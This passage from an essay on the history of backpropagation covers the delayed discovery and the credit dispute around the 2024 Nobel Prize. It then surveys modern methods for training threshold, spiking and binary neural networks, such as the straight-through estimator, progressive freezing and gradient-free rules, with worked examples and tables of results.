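Much of the second delay arose because researchers worked in separate communities. Linnainmaa's readers were numerical analysts, and Ivakhnenko and Amari worked far from the American groups. In 1975 Werbos lent his thesis to Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, who let it get buried under other papers. Its title referred to new tools for the behavioural sciences, and Kanal later wondered whether he would have read it if the title had mentioned training multilayer networks. But poor communication accounts for only part of the delay, since Werbos had explained the idea to Ho, who knew the control theory, and to Minsky, who knew the neural networks. He also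 approached Stephen Grossberg, who told him that the work either had been done before or was wrong.

Fear of local minima also helps explain why Minsky and Hinton heard about backpropagation and put it aside. It cannot explain why nobody thought of the method, since only someone already considering gradient descent would worry about where it might stop. According to Werbos, Minsky had also had a discouraging experience with a "jitters" machine he once built, which estimated slopes by changing its settings and measuring the result, one slope per cycle. Such a machine learns extremely slowly when it has many settings, however good the method of descent. In 1971 nobody had evidence that the fear of local minima was exaggerated, but Rumelhart's group later showed that it was for small networks.

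BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, says that Amari's 1967 method could not yet be put to practical use because computing power was limited. Computers of the 1950s were already fast enough for the XOR network, so their speed did not prevent anyone from discovering backpropagation, but it made a persuasive demonstration expensive. If words average five letters, NETtalk's 50 passes through 1,024 words covered about 256,000 letters, which would have taken a VAX a day and a half at two letters per second. By Schmidhuber's estimate, computing cost about 1,000 times as much in 1970 as in 1985. Someone who had backpropagation in 1970 could have used it to solve XOR and parity, but could hardly have afforded to train NETtalk.

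### The dispute over credit

Schmidhuber, a prominent neural network researcher, is the most persistent critic of the usual history. He acknowledges an apparent conflict of interest, since his account gives much space to his own group's work. His main complaint is that several researchers who republished backpropagation in the 1980s did not cite the earlier work, even in later surveys. He also disputes that researchers abandoned the field from 1969 until the 1980s, and says that Ivakhnenko and Lapa had solved the problem raised in *Perceptrons* four years before the book appeared. He is right that people were training hidden layers in those years, but "solved" is too strong. Parity was the book's standard example, and fitting units one layer at a time can fail on it even with only three inputs.

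In a 1995 interview, Rumelhart calmly discussed who had discovered backpropagation first. He had not known about Werbos, and he regarded the derivations as independent discoveries, "at least three and maybe more". He conceded that his group might have searched the literature better, but said that the earlier discoverers had not done much with the idea. That is unfair to Werbos, who had spent years trying to publish and apply it. In 2020, during a public exchange with Schmidhuber, Hinton wrote that press claims that he had invented backpropagation were "completely wrong", and that this was a rare case of an academic feeling he had received too much credit (Synced, 2020).

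The dispute resumed when Hinton and John Hopfield won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) gives much of its space to Hopfield's networks and the Boltzmann machine. The committee wrote that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had "reinvented" backpropagation, a scheme that others had applied to related problems, and cited Linnainmaa and Werbos. It thought it more important that the three had trained networks with a hidden layer to do things that are impossible without one, and had explained what the hidden units were doing. The committee was right to separate the algorithm from the demonstration, but it did not mention Amari and Saito's simulation, which had already dealt with classes that no single unit can separate. The 1986 work has a stronger claim to credit for the range of its tasks and its analysis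 of what the hidden units had learned.

In March 2025, Bradford invited a machine-learning mailing list to a discussion of the Nobel Prize (*IAIFI Research Panel*, 2025). Schmidhuber replied that it was "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". He agreed, however, that the committee had correctly cited Linnainmaa and Werbos on backpropagation, and that Rumelhart and his colleagues had shown that the method can produce useful representations in hidden layers. He objected that Hinton's later surveys had left out Linnainmaa and Amari, and that the committee had passed over the work on hidden layers in Ukraine and Japan.

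Plagiarism usually means copying, and nothing in Schmidhuber's message shows that Rumelhart had seen any of the earlier derivations. Schmidhuber concedes that some of what he calls plagiarism may have been unintentional. He argues more convincingly that authors should credit earlier work once they learn of it, even if that is after they publish. Grossberg also protested the prize and pointed out that many people had developed backpropagation before Hinton.

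Amari congratulated the winners and added that the research had origins in Japan as well. He told Science Portal that he had considered leaving out "as well", but felt that this would be disrespectful to Rosenblatt and others who had come before him. Amari received the Kyoto Prize in 2025. The prize's *Shun-ichi Amari* (2025) lists his 1967 paper first among his works and calls it a foundation for machine learning. In November of that year the Technical University of Berlin gave him an honorary doctorate, and BIFOLD credited him with the first algorithm for training multilayer networks by stochastic gradient descent. This claim doesn't conflict with the work of Ivakhnenko and Lapa, who trained multilayer networks two years before Amari's paper but didn't use stochastic gradient descent.

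## Training networks of threshold units today

Most researchers adopted smooth units and backpropagation together in 1986, so we need later experiments to tell whether the step function had been the obstacle. Such experiments exist because engineers have since returned to threshold units, this time with backpropagation available, mainly to reduce computation. Colombo, Pittorino and Roveri (2025), in *Training multi-layer binary neural networks with random local binary error signals*, estimate that adding or multiplying two ordinary 32-bit numbers takes around 10,000 logic gates. A single gate can multiply two values that are each +1 or −1.

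### The straight-through estimator

The most common way to train threshold units is to apply the step as usual in the forward pass, then calculate gradients in the backward pass as if each unit's output were its weighted sum. This treats the step as having a slope of 1. Hinton proposed the method in a 2012 lecture, and Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, named it the straight-through estimator.

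It can repair the XOR network with one mistake. For (1, 1), hidden unit A fires, B stays silent with a sum of −0.3, and the output is 1 instead of 0. The true slopes are all zero. If 1 replaces the slope of every step, the output error signal is 1 − 0 = 1, A's is 1 × 1 = 1 and B's is 1 × (−1) = −1. A's sum should therefore fall and B's should rise, as in the sigmoid network. With a step size of 0.2, one correction gives these values:

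| Unit | New weights | New bias |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.8 | −0.7 |
| B | 1.2, 1.2 | −2.1 |
| Output | 0.8 from A, −1 from B | −0.7 |

The network now computes XOR, and all three units still have hard thresholds. With a step size of 0.1, it needs two corrections. The obstacle was therefore the threshold function's zero slope in the learning calculation, rather than the output of 0 or 1 itself.

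The substitute slope is biased, meaning that its average differs from the true slope. To see by how much, suppose a single noisy unit fires with a probability given by the sigmoid of its weighted sum, the target is 1, and the error is half the squared difference between the target and the output. The average error then changes smoothly with the sum, so it has a true slope that can be compared with the substitute.

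| Weighted sum | Probability of firing | True slope of the average error | Average straight-through signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.426 | −0.122 | −0.574 |
| −5 | 0.007 | −0.003 | −0.993 |

Both signals move the sum in the right direction, but the first is about five times too large and the second about 300 times too large. Multiplying each signal by the sigmoid's slope would reduce the first to −0.140, close to the true value, yet Bengio and his co-authors got better results without this correction.

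They also warned that the signal's sign may be wrong once it has passed through more than one hidden layer. Suppose a silent unit H feeds two threshold units, C with a weight of 1 and D with a weight of −2. C is silent with a sum of −0.5, and D fires with a sum of 10. The network adds their outputs to get 1, but the target is 2. Turning H on would make C fire and leave D firing, so the output would be 2. The estimator gives C and D error signals of −1 each, so H's signal is (−1) × 1 + (−1) × (−2) = 1, which lowers H's sum instead of raising it. The mistake comes from D's term, which the estimator includes even though D is too far above its threshold for H to change its output.

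A popular variant sets the substitute slope to 1 for sums between −1 and 1 and to 0 elsewhere. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) uses it for comparison. With this variant, D passes nothing back, and H gets the correct signal of −1.

*MuProp* (2015) reports that one of the unbiased estimators did significantly better than the straight-through estimator on some tasks. The straight-through estimator's advantage is that its signal varies little from one sample to the next. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) calls it theoretically questionable but still the most popular choice after 13 years, because the sounder method of changing the weights and measuring the loss requires too much computation in large networks.

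### Surrogate gradients for spiking networks

Spiking networks imitate the timing of nerve impulses, so their units fire repeatedly instead of giving one answer per input. *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (Le, 2026) describes a network in which each unit has a potential that keeps 95% of its value from one time step to the next and adds the incoming current. When the potential reaches 1, the unit fires and the potential returns to zero. Any constant current from 0.27 to 0.35 makes a unit fire three times in 15 steps, while a current of 0.36 makes it fire five times. Between such jumps, the number of firings has zero slope with respect to the current, as the output of any threshold unit does with respect to its input.

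The usual remedy is the same idea under a different name, surrogate gradients. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) explains that the forward pass keeps the spikes, while the backward pass replaces the step's slope with that of a smooth curve. One common curve, the "fast sigmoid", has a slope of 1/(1 + d)² at distance d from the threshold, so the signal is strongest for units that nearly fired or only just did. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the straight-through estimator is the special case in which the curve is a straight line.

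The backward pass has to go through every time step as well as every layer. This makes the method unsuitable for training on neuromorphic chips, which run spiking networks directly in hardware.

### Why rectified linear units train

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive sums through unchanged and outputs 0 for negative ones, needs no substitute slope, although it has a kink at 0 and is flat on one side. A sum rarely falls exactly on the kink, and when it does, software assigns a slope, usually 0.

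The flat side of a ReLU can still stop a unit from learning. If A and B in the original XOR network were ReLUs, B's sums for the four patterns would be −2.3, −1.3, −1.3 and −0.3. B would always output 0 and never receive an error signal. Such a unit is called dead. With a bias of −1.3 instead of −2.3, B's sum is positive for one of the four patterns, (1, 1), and B can learn from that pattern. Its sum there is 0.7, so if the output unit passes on its sum without a threshold, the network's output is 1.5 − 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.3. The target is 0, so B's error signal is 0.3 × (−1) × 1 = −0.3, and training raises B's sum, as it should.

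Gradient descent therefore needs each unit to have a useful slope for enough of the examples, but the function need not be smooth or have a slope everywhere. One of the methods Bengio proposed in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons* (2013) likewise worked with functions "that are not flat for all of their range", such as the rectifier, but not with the hard threshold.

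In deep networks, the ReLU even avoids the sigmoid's problem of shrinking error signals. The sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, so, leaving aside the effect of the weights, ten layers of sigmoids multiply an error signal by less than a millionth, while ten active ReLUs multiply it by 1.

### Binary networks in 2025 and 2026

The closest test of the step function's role comes from Smith and Islam (2026), in *Layerwise Progressive Freezing Enables STE-Free Training of Deep Binary Neural Networks*. They trained ResNets, a standard type of image classifier, with 18 and 50 layers, and tested them on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The first column of results in the table is for a control with binary weights but continuous unit outputs. The networks in the other two columns have both binary weights and threshold units.

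| Network and test | Continuous outputs, straight-through | Threshold units, straight-through | Threshold units, progressive freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 77.8% | 80.9% |
| 50 layers, CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 51.5% | 69.5% |
| 18 layers, ImageNet | 65.5% | 41.9% | 39.5% |
| 50 layers, ImageNet | 67.8% | 30.8% | 34.2% |

Binary outputs reduce accuracy far more than binary weights do, and the drop grows with depth. For comparison, an 18-layer ResNet with full-precision weights and outputs usually reaches 93% to 95% on CIFAR-10 and about 70% on ImageNet. Part of the gap is due to Smith and Islam's deliberately simple training procedure.

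Progressive freezing, their own method, uses no substitute slope. Each unit starts with a continuous output that equals its weighted sum but is limited to the range from −1 to 1. Training then turns the units into threshold units one layer at a time, from the input to the output. Error signals pass only through units that are still continuous, so they can always travel back from the output to the layer being converted.

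Smith and Islam also reversed the order, so that the layers nearest the output became threshold units first and blocked the signals to earlier layers. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell from 53.8% to 28.4% with 18 layers and from 40.0% to 8.6% with 50. Reversing the order made little difference when only the weights were binary. This is strong evidence that a step's zero slope stops earlier layers from learning. The reversed networks still did better than the 1% expected from guessing, perhaps because the earlier layers had learned something before the signals were blocked. A ResNet's skip connections can also carry some of the signal around a threshold unit.

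More specialised designs come much closer to full-precision accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Batch Normalization-Free Fully Integer Quantized Neural Networks via Progressive Tandem Learning* (2025) reports 90.8% for VGG-Small, a compact image network, with binary weights and outputs. Gupta, Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond a Single Sign*, used the straight-through estimator and reached 92.1% with an 18-layer binary ResNet, though this was their best test result at any point in training. A binary vision transformer with 21.6 million parameters reached only 75.8%.

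Gupta and his co-authors addressed a separate weakness of threshold units. A unit with a sum of 0.1 sends the same output as one with a sum of 10, so the next layer cannot distinguish between them. The researchers compared each sum with two thresholds and passed on both results. This raised the transformer's accuracy from 74.6% to 75.8% and the ResNet's from 91.9% to 92.1%. Poor error signals therefore do not account for all the accuracy that binary networks lose.

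Few of these networks consist entirely of threshold units. Smith and Islam kept the first and last layers in full precision, and the transformer has a path that carries continuous values alongside the binary ones.

### Training without gradients

Some recent methods use neither true nor substitute slopes. Le's method, PolyStep, needs only the value of the loss, the overall error that training is meant to reduce. It divides the network's adjustable numbers into small blocks, tries a step in several directions within each block, and moves towards the directions that gave lower losses. The trial steps have to be large enough to cross thresholds. In a test on a network with rounded weights, 99.5% of very small trial steps left the loss unchanged, compared with 0.04% of steps 100 times larger.

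Le used PolyStep to train a spiking network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and ten outputs to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. It reached 93.0% accuracy, while the best competing gradient-free method reached 79.6% with the same number of loss evaluations. An ordinary network of this size usually reaches about 98% with backpropagation. PolyStep used 15.5 million evaluations for 3,180 updates, or nearly 4,900 per update, whereas backpropagation uses one forward and one backward pass per update. The number of evaluations grows with the number of dimensions searched, and the accuracy of a network with 4.2 million parameters stayed close to chance.

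Colombo, Pittorino and Roveri avoided both the backward pass and the search by giving every layer its own targets. A fixed set of random connections turns each layer's outputs into a prediction of the class. If the prediction is wrong or too uncertain, each unit's target is the sign of its connection to the correct class. Among the units in each group that miss their targets, the rule corrects only the one nearest its threshold. In a layer of 525 units, at most five change per example.

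With two such layers, the network classified 83% of CIFAR-10 and 90% of Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, but its inputs were features from AlexNet, an image network already trained by backpropagation. The rule also trained networks with ten hidden layers, though accuracy soon stopped improving with depth. On an artificial task, a binary network scored 79% and a full-precision network scored 56%, but both had the same amount of memory, so the full-precision network had only five units per hidden layer while the binary network had 35. When the networks were the same size, the binary ones kept most of the full-precision accuracy.

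*BEP* (Colombo, Pittorino and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, restores the backward pass in binary form. To set a hidden unit's target, its rule multiplies each of the next layer's targets by the connecting weight, adds the results and takes the sign of the sum. Units far from their thresholds pass nothing back. For the XOR network's mistake, the rule gives A a target of "off" and B a target of "on".

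The new rule beat the earlier one by up to 6.9 percentage points in small networks, but the difference shrank as the networks grew. It also trained recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back into themselves, with 1,035 units on 30 time-series tasks, and beat a gradient-based method with substitute slopes by 10.6 points on average. With batch normalisation, which rescales the weighted sums during training, the gradient-based method did better than the new rule on 17 of the 30 tasks. Colombo and his colleagues have not yet applied their rule to convolutional networks or to tasks on the scale of ImageNet.

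Of these methods, the one with separate targets for every layer is closest to what researchers could have built in the 1960s. It combines Rosenblatt's fixed random connections and error correction with the Stanford group's preference for units near their thresholds. MADALINE Rule II later extended that preference to several trained layers. The method's results suggest that hidden threshold units can learn something useful without a backward pass, but so far only in small networks, and its best image results depended on features found by backpropagation. The threshold networks that Smith and Islam trained on ImageNet all learned from error signals sent backwards through the layers, a calculation the groups of the 1960s lacked.
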